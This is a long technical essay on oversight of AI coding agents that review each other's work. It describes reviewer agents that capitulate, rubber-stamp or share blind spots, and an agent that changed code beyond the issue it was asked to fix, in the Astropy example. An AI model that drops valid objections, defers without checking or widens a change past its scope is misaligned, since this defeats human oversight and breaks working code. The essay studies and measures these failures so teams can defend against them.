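| Reviewer plus critic, revised prompts | 0.533 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Reviewer plus critic, original prompts | 0.457 |

The original protocol came last, behind even a lone reviewer. Qiu and Gill examined its failures and describe two of them in detail.

One problem was over-decomposition, or breaking a review into too many thin comments. The reviewer had found a real bug but also listed two or three tentative concerns. The critic endorsed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five as fabricated. The review scored 0.250. The critic was supposed to filter out weak findings, but its agreement made them look better supported.

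The other was capitulation, in which an agent withdraws a valid objection without seeing new evidence. Here the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer rebutted the objection with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then changed its verdict to AGREE, so the final review omitted the bug. That review scored 0.286, while MARS caught the bug and scored 0.667.

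Qiu and Gill call both outcomes false consensus, because the agents agreed without enough evidence. In the capitulation case, one agent had found the bug, but a developer who saw only the final verdict would think both agents had checked the change and found nothing wrong. A pipeline should therefore save the whole exchange and show any withdrawn objection beside the verdict.

The revised prompts kept the same two agents but made the critic choose among three verdicts:

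| Critic's verdict | What it means | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every finding is real and nothing is missing | Keep all the findings |
| Disagree, with evidence | The critic cites code that contradicts a finding | Correct or drop the finding |
| Disagree, with a concern | The critic doubts a finding but can't cite code against it | Cite code that confirms the finding, or code that refutes it |

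Suppose the reviewer reports the double sale on the theatre's website and the critic calls it far-fetched. Under the original prompts, the reviewer could back down. Under the revised prompts, it must either show that the code doesn't reserve the seat or point to the code that does, so the critic's doubt alone can't remove the finding.

The rules are less strict about bugs that the critic adds. Whatever type of verdict the critic gives, the reviewer must include any bug that the critic says the reviewer missed. This would have kept the real bug in the capitulation case, but it could also let in a speculative one, as happened in the over-decomposition case. Requiring the critic to cite code for the bugs it adds would prevent this.

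The improvement from 0.457 to 0.533 is promising but weak evidence that the new prompts would work elsewhere. Qiu and Gill revised them after studying failures on this benchmark, then tested them on the same 100 pull requests. They did not revise the other methods' prompts in the same way. They also don't report whether the two failed reviews were correct the second time. A convincing test would use pull requests that nobody had looked at while writing the prompts.

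The scoring adds more uncertainty. The judge rewards comments that resemble what a person wrote, so an agent that finds a real bug the person missed can lose points, as Qiu and Gill acknowledge. The judge agreed fairly well with human annotators (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that it can match comments, not that the human comments covered every problem or that a higher-scoring reviewer would settle more disputes correctly.

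### Finding the cause or widening the change

The third test covered all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The main agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and followed the protocol from written instructions, without separate software to enforce each step. With the reviewer and critic, it resolved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for a single agent. It resolved 18 more issues than the single agent but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The test used the original version with two verdicts, so it doesn't show how the revised prompts would perform.

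This is the most useful of the three tests because its sample is larger, though the lead over one agent is still within the margin of error for two separate samples. The critic protocol's main agent also wrote a plan and had it reviewed before changing any code, while MARS reviewed only the finished change. Planning, which is separate from how the protocol handles disagreement, could account for some or all of the difference. Every test used one model, so the results may not carry over to other models, or to a reviewer and critic that run on different ones.

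One issue shows how a critic can help. In Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, clearing a chart also erased settings that hid certain labels. The single agent and MARS tried to restore the settings afterwards, and both failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in the critic protocol made the same mistake at first, but the critic noticed it. The main agent then changed the code that erased the settings and passed the tests with a shorter patch.

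The opposite happened with another issue, a request for a new option for writing tables in Astropy, a library for astronomers. The single agent added it in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the critic protocol, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main agent removed an existing setting, added a new reading function and failed the tests. Qiu and Gill blame these extra changes for the failure, although they don't report testing the patch without them.

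The instructions may have contributed. The MARS instructions included a check for unrelated additions. In the critic protocol, the main agent was told to fix only the issue described, but the reviewer's checklist, which included correctness, security and architecture, left out scope. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope. A simpler option would be to require reviewers to cite, for each change they request, either the sentence in the issue that calls for it or a failure that would occur without it.

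### Deciding when the discussion is over

*HCP-MAD* (2026) offers another way to discourage capitulation. Its prompt instructs a debater to change its answer only after finding a specific error in its own reasoning, and to keep the answer if unsure. If the debate doesn't resolve the question, new agents answer it without seeing the discussion, and a vote decides. The debaters' arguments therefore can't influence the new agents, though both groups can still have the same blind spots.

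The prompt also includes advice that keeping the same answer for two or more rounds suggests high confidence, and that a debater should be especially cautious about changing such an answer. This is risky for a reviewer, because an agent can repeat a mistake as easily as a correct answer. It would be better to require an agent that withdraws an objection to cite the code or test result that answers it, and an agent that maintains one to name the input or sequence of events that causes the failure.

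Software can refuse to close a dispute until the agent withdrawing its objection cites a line of code. It can't check whether the citation is relevant, so a false consensus can still get through if the agent cites a real but useless line. Someone has to check a sample of closed disputes, and a team can also test its agents on changes with known bugs to see how often they give in.

Voting and debate work only when the code or a test contains the answer. Reviewer agents can establish, for example, whether a theatre's website might sell the same seat twice. But suppose they agree that it could, and one wants to reserve the seat for ten minutes while the customer pays, while another wants to give it to whoever pays first. They could choose an option by vote or debate, but that wouldn't tell them which one the theatre prefers.

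## Testing whether agents rubber-stamp each other

An agent rubber-stamps a change when it approves the change without checking it. A team whose agents review each other's work needs to know how often this happens, but can't tell from how often the agents agree. Suppose ten of 100 changes are defective. Two agents would agree on every change if both approved all 100, and also if both rejected only the ten defective ones.

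An agent can also check a change carefully and still miss the defect. If a second agent has the same blind spot, the log shows two approvals, just as it would if neither agent had looked. Shared blind spots and rubber-stamping need different remedies, so a good test has to distinguish between them.

### The mathematics of shared blind spots

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a defect with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, the reviewers miss defects independently. If *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same ones. The probability that both miss a defect is:

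P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the answer for independent reviewers, and the second adds the overlap between their blind spots. If each reviewer misses 30% of defects, the formula gives:

| Correlation *r* | Both miss the defect | Second reviewer misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

An independent second reviewer therefore catches 70% of what the first one misses. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches 35%, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none.

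Correlation matters even more, relative to the error rate, when the reviewers are good. If each misses only 8% of defects, two independent reviewers both miss 0.64% of them. At a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 4.3%, almost seven times as many.

When the reviewers have different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)). A team can also solve it for *r*, using the number of defects that each reviewer missed and the number that both missed.

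### How often models make the same mistakes

Strong models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation was 0.42 across all pairs of leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, so choosing a different company made no visible difference in this test.

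Other studies do find that models from the same family are more alike. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models on questions about images, the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a company or an underlying architecture raised this kind of agreement, but so did accuracy. Two highly accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

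Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more judges to a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families answered questions about how sentences relate to each other. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge.

None of the tasks above involved code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 48 working versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran them all on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Among the 21 versions that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of pairs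 from different tools.

Most of the faulty versions made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger. A reviewing agent with the same misunderstanding would probably approve code with this mistake. However, all the versions were written from a single specification, and versions of other programs may share fewer mistakes.

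*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the closest measurement to agentic code review. Song used ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. In one set of reviews, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed the same 65, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent, a correlation of roughly 0.31. Repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%.

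For two strong models from different families, a reasonable first guess is that their misses have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. If each model missed 30% of defects, both would miss the same 15% to 22% of all defects. The actual correlation depends on the models, the prompts and the kind of code, so a team should measure its own.

### Planting known defects

Monperrus proposes three measures for agent reviewers, two of which concern missed defects. Recall is the share of planted or independently confirmed defects that the agent detects, and escape rate is the share of defects that reach production despite its approval. Escape rate takes months to measure and leaves out bugs nobody has noticed yet, while a team can measure recall in days by planting defects.

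To build the test set, the team takes changes from its own history that have run in production for months without trouble. It leaves half of them unchanged as known-good examples and plants one defect in each of the others. Bugs the team once fixed are ideal, because undoing the fix brings back a mistake somebody made. The set should include several kinds of defects, such as logic errors, missing permission checks, timing problems and forgotten requirements. For each defect, someone writes a test that fails with the defect and passes without it, and hides that test from the reviewers.

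A few of the defects should be blatant, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. An agent that approves those is probably not checking at all. If it catches the blatant defects but misses the subtle ones, it more likely has a blind spot.

The agents then review the changes with their usual prompts and tools, in a copy of the pipeline that cannot merge anything. Each reviewer works in its own session, and the software saves its verdict and findings before it sees anyone else's. After that, the reviewers debate, vote or report to a coordinator as they normally would, and the software saves the final verdict. The team calculates three rates:

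| Measure | What to count | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects | Defective changes approved, or rejected only for an unrelated reason | All defective changes |
| Capitulation | Valid objections withdrawn without new evidence | All valid first objections |
| Wrong blocks | Good changes blocked | All good changes |

The third measure guards against a reviewer that catches every defect by objecting to everything. Jin and Chen found in their experiments that models reject a lot of correct code.

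A person has to decide which findings describe the planted defect. Song used software instead, which could credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described a different problem. The software also counted a finding as a false alarm if it identified a real error that nobody had planted. When a reviewer objects to a supposedly good change, someone should investigate before calling the objection wrong.

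In a hypothetical test, two reviewers check 60 defective changes. Each misses 18 defects in its first verdict, including 12 that both miss. The joint miss rate is 20%, compared with 9% if the reviewers were independent, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.52. At least one reviewer objects to each of the other 48 changes. During discussion, the reviewers drop their objections to eight of these without any new evidence, so the pair approves 20 defective changes, compared with 18 for either reviewer alone.

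In this example, discussion made the review worse, which is visible only from the saved first verdicts. Those verdicts also help identify remedies. A different model might catch some of the 12 defects that both reviewers missed, but the other eight need a better rule for withdrawing objections.

The team can also test directly whether one agent's approval sways another. It gives a reviewer the same changes in two separate sessions, and in one session it attaches a second agent's approval to every change. If the reviewer misses clearly more defects when it sees the approvals, it is deferring to them. Repeating both sessions a few times helps separate deference from ordinary variation between runs.

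*JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to fact-checking. It tests panels of AI judges on deliberately corrupted claims to see which errors they miss together, then checks the riskiest approvals against sources. Similarly, if tests showed that two code reviewers both tend to miss timing bugs, a pipeline could stress-test every change to concurrent code, even when both reviewers approve it.

### How many defects to plant

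Reviewers who catch all 60 planted defects in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 5%, because a reviewer with that rate would catch all 60 about one time in 20. When there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of defects. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 defects and no misses.

The same arithmetic applies to each kind of defect. If only ten of the 60 are permission errors and the agent catches all ten, it could still have a miss rate of about 26% for that kind of error. Having the agent review the same ten changes repeatedly would show how consistent it is, but wouldn't replace testing it on a wider range of defects.

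An overall correlation can also hide a serious weakness in one area. Hossain and colleagues simulated a group of judges with a common bias who all failed on the same examples. The overall correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions became less reliable. A team should therefore list and read the defects that all its reviewers missed, as well as calculating *r*.

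A smaller sample may be enough to compare two versions of a pipeline if both review the same changes, because only the defects that one version catches and the other misses matter. If the new version catches eight that the old one missed and misses one that the old one caught, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The team should rerun the test whenever it changes a model or prompt, and add new defects so that it doesn't tune its prompts to the old ones.

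### How well the remedies work

Using reviewers from different model families can help, but the evidence doesn't show whether the benefit comes from using a different model or a better one. In Song's experiment, one Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But in a comparison on 145 errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the mixed pair raised its total from 85 to 87. Song also reanalysed an older public dataset of errors in AI responses and found no detectable advantage for a mixed pair.

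The direction of the review can matter more than the mix. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review and rewrite their own and each other's. The reviewers could not run the code:

| Author | Reviewer | Pass rate before review | After review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
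|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The same two families produced the largest improvement in one order and the only decline when the order was reversed. At least one fix was trivial, since Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program. Reviewers had to submit a complete program every time, which probably encouraged needless rewriting. A reviewer that only reports findings might do less damage, but a false finding can still lead the author to break working code.

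Adding a weaker model isn't a good way to get independence either. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models were almost uncorrelated (0.07), but a panel combining them was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. When choosing a reviewer, catching many defects should matter more than catching defects that other reviewers miss.

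A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the conversation in which the author justified its choices, so it should be less inclined to defend them. In Song's data, fresh sessions scored an average F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fresh reviewers also worked without the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the author's justifications. Asking the model to review its work a second time in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly below the fresh sessions. A fresh session is easy to set up and seems safer than a second review in the original one, but a team shouldn't treat it as an independent opinion.

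Hiding the original request from the reviewer is a separate choice. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment, and it would prevent a product-fit reviewer from doing its job.

**Blind first verdicts.** Reviewers can't copy each other's verdicts if they commit to their own before seeing any others. Evidence that this reduces misses in code review is still lacking. The general experiments on voting and debate support it indirectly, since separate answers did about as well as discussion or better. Song also describes an earlier pilot, without peer review, in which agents that could see previous conclusions only confirmed them. An agent can still give in later, but a team needs its blind verdict to measure how often that happens.

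Requiring agents to cite code for their objections and rebuttals is meant to keep them from dropping valid objections. The reviewer and critic in *Adversarial Review* scored higher once their prompts included such a rule, but the study didn't measure how often agents dropped valid objections before and after the change, so the rule's effect on this problem is untested. Citations also can't help with a defect that neither agent noticed.

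Running executable tests on the code is the best-supported way to correct a false consensus about facts, as the OpenSSL case showed, but it works only for behaviour that the tests exercise. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had passed 200 random tests before the main trial, but 21 failed later. Most of those failures were rare. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests. The worst program, which failed on about 1% of inputs, still had roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing them all.

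Tests aimed at difficult cases would do better than random ones, but an agent that misunderstands the specification may write tests with the same misunderstanding. None of the experiments here compared reviewers that can execute code with reviewers that can only read it, so it would be useful to run the planted-defect test with each.

A "no self-review" rule is sensible if it stops an agent from approving its own work in the same session, because the agent may carry its assumptions from writing into reviewing. Banning every review by the same model goes further than the evidence supports. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 fixed many of its own drafts, though Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own. Self-critique brought no improvement in *Adversarial Review*, and judge models can favour code from their own family. A team can allow same-model review as an extra check, but it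 should measure how much that check catches before counting it as a second approval.

Redundancy can be worthwhile even when agents aren't fully independent. Ron and colleagues combined their programs into every possible group of three and let the majority decide each output. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, despite the strong correlation. Programs voting on outputs are different from agents reviewing code, but the result shows why a team should measure the benefit of a second opinion before giving up on it.

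### Giving people the same test

So far, the test has measured approval, but testing an arbiter requires disputes. The team can build these from planted defects that one reviewer caught and another missed, and from good changes that one reviewer approved and another rejected, so that each case has a known answer. A person, a coordinator agent and a panel of agents then rule on the same cases with the same evidence, and the team compares how many defective changes each approves and how many good ones each blocks.

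Hidden tests can't establish what the product should do, so requirements disputes need another source of correct answers. The team can use past disputes that the product's owner has settled, after removing the ruling from everything the arbiter can read. The comparison should cover requirements disputes and factual disputes separately, since an arbiter may be good at one and poor at the other.

For a realistic result, people should meet the test cases during their ordinary work. Someone who has been given an afternoon to find planted bugs will look harder than someone dealing with the fortieth brief of the week. The team can tell people that test cases exist without saying which, and software can stop any planted change from merging after the verdict. Several people can share the cases. The team should use the results to improve the process, not to rate individuals, or people will start rejecting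 anything doubtful to protect their scores.

The time people spend on a review is a poor substitute for this test. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers looked at human-written code for longer when it was labeled as AI-written than when it had no label, but their eye movements gave no sign of a more thorough review.

People have shared blind spots too. In the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated, 27 programmers independently wrote the interceptor program, and their versions also failed together more often than chance would predict. Still, people may differ from each other more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, and forecasting is very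 different from code review.

A person can be a more useful second reviewer than another agent, even with a higher miss rate, if the person's misses have little correlation with the first agent's. Suppose the first agent misses 30% of defects. If a second agent also misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.56, both agents miss the same 21% of defects. If a person misses 40%, but with a correlation of only 0.1, the agent and the person both miss only 14%. The correlation could be much higher if the person is tired and trusts the agent's approval. The team can test this by giving the agent and the person the same planted defects and counting how many both miss.

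## Working out the delay and the cost

To choose between a person and an agent as arbiter, a team needs to know how often each is wrong, what a ruling costs, how long it takes, and how much is lost if it is wrong. A person who makes half as many mistakes as an agent can still be the wrong arbiter for a dispute about the wording of an error message if the change has to wait until tomorrow for a ruling. Agents' costs and speeds are easy to measure. The loss from a wrong ruling often matters most, but it is much harder to estimate.

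### What an agent's review costs

Cloudflare publishes detailed figures for its AI reviews. In its month of data, the average review cost $1.19. Ranked separately by cost and by duration, the reviews came out as follows:

| Percentile | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.98 | 3 min 39 s |
| 90th | $2.36 | 6 min 27 s |
| 95th | $2.93 | 7 min 29 s |
| 99th | $4.45 | 10 min 21 s |

Reviews of the smallest changes cost $0.20 on average, middle-tier reviews $0.67, and full reviews $1.68. Full reviews made up 60% of the runs but about 85% of the spending, so a team trying to cut its bill should start with those. Merge requests averaged 2.7 reviews and cost about $3.25 each, and the month's total was roughly $156,000.

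The coordinator wrote about half of the output tokens in those reviews. Cloudflare reserves its most expensive models for coordinators, and those models accounted for about 52% of the cost, or roughly $0.62 of the average review. That includes writing up the results, which the coordinator has to do even when the reviewers agree, so settling disputes probably cost Cloudflare well under a dollar per review.

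Another company might pay more for the same system. Cloudflare counts the model behind its documentation, release and instruction-file reviewers as free because it runs on Cloudflare's own platform. That model processed 11.7 billion input tokens that month. Most of the text sent to the other models qualified for a lower price because those models had recently processed the same text. The $1.19 covers only model use, not the pay of the engineers who built the system.

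Commercial prices vary much more. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation gives an average of $15 to $25 and 20 minutes per review. One such review costs more than a developer's average day of Claude Code use, which Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts at about $13. Macroscope, another seller of AI review, charges new customers $0.05 per kilobyte of changed code, with a 10-kilobyte minimum, so its cheapest review costs $0.50. Hacktron charges $1 for each pull request beyond the limit in a customer's plan.

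GitHub (2026) bills its Copilot reviews in two ways. Since June 2026, each review has used AI Credits, which pay for the model. Reviews of private code also use minutes of GitHub Actions, the service that runs them. A team has to try the product on its own changes to learn what a review costs.

These prices don't show which product is the best value, because the products do different amounts of checking on different changes. They also go out of date quickly. *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026), by Codacy, a competing vendor, found that three of five products changed their billing models between April and June. Anthropic has since added quick, standard and deep review levels, so its average price may have changed too.

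An approval can also cost money when the agent giving it has no base charge. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes one such agent, from Anthropic, which approves changes under a policy the team writes. If that policy relies on Claude's review, it triggers a paid review, even in observe-only mode. Anthropic recommends that mode as a first step, so a team should budget for the trial too.

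### Why people take so long

A ruling that takes a person 15 minutes can take hours to arrive because the dispute has to wait in a queue. At Cloudflare, the median wait for a first human review was often hours long. Those were ordinary reviews, but disputes wait in the same way.

Suppose one arbiter can settle four disputes an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a dispute's arrival to its ruling is:

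hours to a ruling = 1 / (4 − disputes arriving per hour)

| Disputes per hour | Share of time the arbiter is busy | Average time to a ruling | Average number of open disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 3 |
| 3.5 | 87.5% | 2 hours | 7 |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours | 19 |

In every row, the arbiter spends an average of 15 minutes working on each dispute, and the rest of the delay is waiting. An arbiter who is busy half the time can clear a burst of disputes in the next quiet spell. One who is busy 95% of the time has hardly any quiet spells, so the backlog from one busy hour is still there in the next. If four or more disputes arrive per hour, the backlog keeps growing.

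The formula assumes that disputes arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that ruling times vary at random, with many short and a few long. It also assumes that a single arbiter takes disputes in order and does nothing else. The result is a long-run average, and a queue that starts empty would take many working days to reach the five-hour average. Even then, about one in 20 disputes in this model takes more than three times as long as the average.

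Waits are shorter when rulings vary less in length. If every ruling took exactly 15 minutes, the average time to resolve a dispute would fall from an hour to about 38 minutes at three disputes per hour, and from five hours to just over two and a half at 3.8. Real arbiters have meetings and go home at night, while agents can open twenty pull requests at once or work overnight. Both lengthen the wait, so a team should check the formula against its own records.

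Small improvements help most when the arbiter is nearly at capacity. Suppose 3.8 disputes arrive an hour. If a good decision brief cuts the average ruling from 15 minutes to 12, the arbiter can settle five disputes an hour, and the average time from a dispute's arrival to its ruling falls from five hours to 50 minutes. Settling enough factual disputes beforehand to reduce arrivals to three an hour would instead cut that time to one hour. Adding a second arbiter to the same queue would cut it to about 19 minutes, but would require a second person to be available.

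### When to delegate

An agent's speed and low price are worth having until its extra mistakes cost more than it saves. A team should delegate a kind of dispute to an agent when:

(agent's error rate − person's error rate) × loss from a wrong call < person's cost − agent's cost

The cost of a ruling, whether by a person or an agent, includes the price of the ruling itself and the cost of the delay. Every figure in this example is an assumption. A person spends 15 minutes on a dispute at $120 an hour, or $30. The change waits an hour for the ruling, and each hour of delay costs the company $40, so the total is $70. An agent's ruling costs $1.19, the same as an average Cloudflare review, and takes one minute, which adds $0.67 of delay for a total of $1.86. The agent rules wrongly on 12% of disputes and the person on 6%.

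Delegating saves $70 − $1.86 = $68.14 per dispute. Dividing that by the difference in error rates, 0.06, gives about $1,136. If a wrong call would cost more than that, a person should decide.

When a wrong call costs $500, the agent's mistakes cost an average of $60 per dispute and the person's cost $30. Adding the cost of the rulings brings the expected total to $61.86 for the agent and $100 for the person, so the agent is the better choice. When a wrong call costs $5,000, the total is $601.86 for the agent and $370 for the person, so the person is the better choice.

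The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | A person should decide when a wrong call costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | $1,136 |
| Delay costs nothing because nobody needs the change yet | $480 |
| The wait for a person grows to five hours | $3,802 |
| The agent's ruling costs $20 and takes 20 minutes | $611 |
| The person errs on 10% of disputes | $3,407 |
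| The person errs on 12%, as often as the agent | No amount: the agent should always decide |

A person who merely confirms the agent's recommendations belongs in the last row, and adds $70 to the cost of every ruling.

The row for a longer queue understates the cost of a busy arbiter because each dispute also delays those behind it. When three disputes arrive per hour, sending the arbiter one more adds about four hours of waiting, one for the new dispute and three shared among the others. Counting all four hours raises the cost of delay from $40 to $160 and the threshold from $1,136 to $3,136. A team deciding whether to send more disputes to a busy person should use the higher figure.

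The same rule can compare two agents. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026), an evaluation by the review vendor CodeRabbit, reports that OpenAI's new model caught about 4% more labelled bugs but cost more to run. Whether a stronger model is worth its price depends on the cost of a mistake. If a stronger model adds $2 to the cost of each ruling and lowers the coordinator's error rate from 12% to 11%, it saves money when a wrong ruling costs more than $200.

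### Errors of different kinds and sizes

Error rates from a small test leave the threshold very uncertain. Suppose the agent makes 12 mistakes on a sample of 100 disputes and a person makes 6 on a separate sample of 100. The true difference in error rates could plausibly be as large as 14 percentage points, which would put the threshold at about $490. There could also be no difference, in which case the agent should decide every dispute. Testing both on the same disputes usually narrows the range, but a team should still work out the threshold for the highest and lowest plausible differences. If the loss from a wrong call falls between the two results, the team needs a larger test.

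The two kinds of error also differ in price. Suppose a missed defect costs $5,000 and a wrong block costs $200. The person misses a defect in 3% of disputes and wrongly blocks a good change in another 3%. Here are two agents with the same combined error rate of 12%:

| | Misses a defect | Wrongly blocks a change | Extra loss per dispute compared with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 4% | 8% | $60 |
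| Lenient agent | 8% | 4% | $252 |

The cautious agent's extra mistakes cost less than the $68.14 it saves, so the team should delegate to it. The lenient agent's extra mistakes cost almost four times as much as it saves.

Rare, very large losses are the hardest to include. If 99 out of 100 wrong rulings cost the shop $200 each to put right, and the hundredth leaks its customer list and costs $500,000, the average loss is $5,198. That is well above the threshold of $1,136, so a person should decide even though almost every mistake is cheap. But if the shop estimated the average from its last 50 wrong rulings, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them had caused a leak, and the shop would then put the loss at $200 and delegate.

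It is safer to estimate the loss from the worst that the disputed code could do. Code that can send out or delete customer records belongs in a different class from code that sets the colour of a button, regardless of past incidents. Keeping the classes separate also stops thousands of harmless disputes from hiding a few dangerous ones in the average.

Averages are a poor guide when one mistake could put the company out of business, because the savings from later disputes would come too late. They can also mislead when losses come close together. A coordinator agent that misunderstands a rule may misapply it to every similar dispute that week, before anyone notices the first loss. People repeat mistakes too, but a single coordinator may rule on far more disputes than any one person.

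### Costs that are easy to leave out

The example assumes that one ruling ends the dispute. If each ruling by the agent has a one-in-three chance of failing to settle it, a dispute takes one and a half rounds on average. That adds less than a dollar to the agent's $1.86, but each extra round may also include another revision, test run and full review. At Anthropic's prices, Cloudflare's average of 2.7 reviews per change would cost about $40 to $68.

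How often the pipeline starts a review therefore matters as much as the price of each one. Anthropic's product can review a change once, after every push of new code, or only when someone asks. Anthropic also suggests telling the reviewer to report only important problems after its first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through repeated rounds over style. Adding agents can also multiply the cost of a single round. The reviewer-critic protocol in *Adversarial Review* used about 4.5 times as many tokens as a lone agent.

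Over-editing means changing more code than the problem requires. An arbiter encourages it by upholding a true but trivial finding, or by asking for a fix that changes code beyond the disputed lines. The extra edits can break working code, as some of the rewrites in Xiang and colleagues' experiment did. They also make the change more expensive to review. At Cloudflare, a change that grows from 90 lines to 110 can move from the middle tier to a full review, which costs a dollar more on average.

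The money matters less than the extra code that someone will have to understand later. A team can track over-editing by comparing the code before and after each ruling and counting the changed lines that neither the ruling nor the specification required. If that number keeps growing, the arbiter should name the exact behaviour to fix and tell the implementing agent to leave everything else alone.

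The hardest effect to measure is the knowledge people lose when they stop reading the code. Techzine's *Anthropic integrates Claude Code with Slack* reports second-hand that, in research inside Anthropic, some engineers said working with Claude raised questions about retaining knowledge and developing skills. This is a concern rather than a measured loss, but the earlier example can show how such a loss would affect arbitration.

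Suppose an arbiter who no longer knows the code needs 18 minutes per ruling instead of 15. With three disputes arriving per hour, the average time to a ruling rises from one hour to three, and the person's cost rises from $70 to $156. If the error rate also rises from 6% to 10%, the threshold for involving a person increases from $1,136 to about $7,700.

On those figures, the team should delegate many more disputes. Its people would then see even less of the code and become slower and less accurate, which would make delegation look even better although the agent had not improved. A team that recalculates the threshold every few months should therefore check which error rate has changed. If the threshold is rising because its people are getting worse, the team should include the time they need to keep up with the code in the cost of delegating.

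## Deciding which disputes reach a person and what agents may approve

A team can use a break-even loss to decide which kinds of dispute are worth a person's time. But nobody can calculate one for each dispute as it arises, so the pipeline needs rules that software can apply immediately. Meta and Vercel, a company that hosts websites, have published detailed rules on which changes can merge without human approval. These rules cover approval, so a team has to adapt them before using them to choose an arbiter.

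### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves low-risk diffs so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Over a year, diffs per developer at Meta rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

When an agent submits a diff that removes an unused function, RADAR first checks whether the diff is eligible. Meta's coding agent, RACER, works from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. A daily cap of 10 to 2,000 diffs limits the damage a faulty runbook can do. RADAR also excludes diffs that touch open-source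 code, code that needs additional reviews, or code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law on financial reporting.

Meta then gives the diff the same risk score it uses to decide which diffs need an extra reviewer. A diff from a runbook with a strong record must rank among the safest 50% of diffs, and one from most other AI sources among the safest 20%. For human authors, the default is the safest 5%. Each organisation within Meta can adjust these limits, and one has relaxed its limit so far that agents' diffs effectively skip this check.

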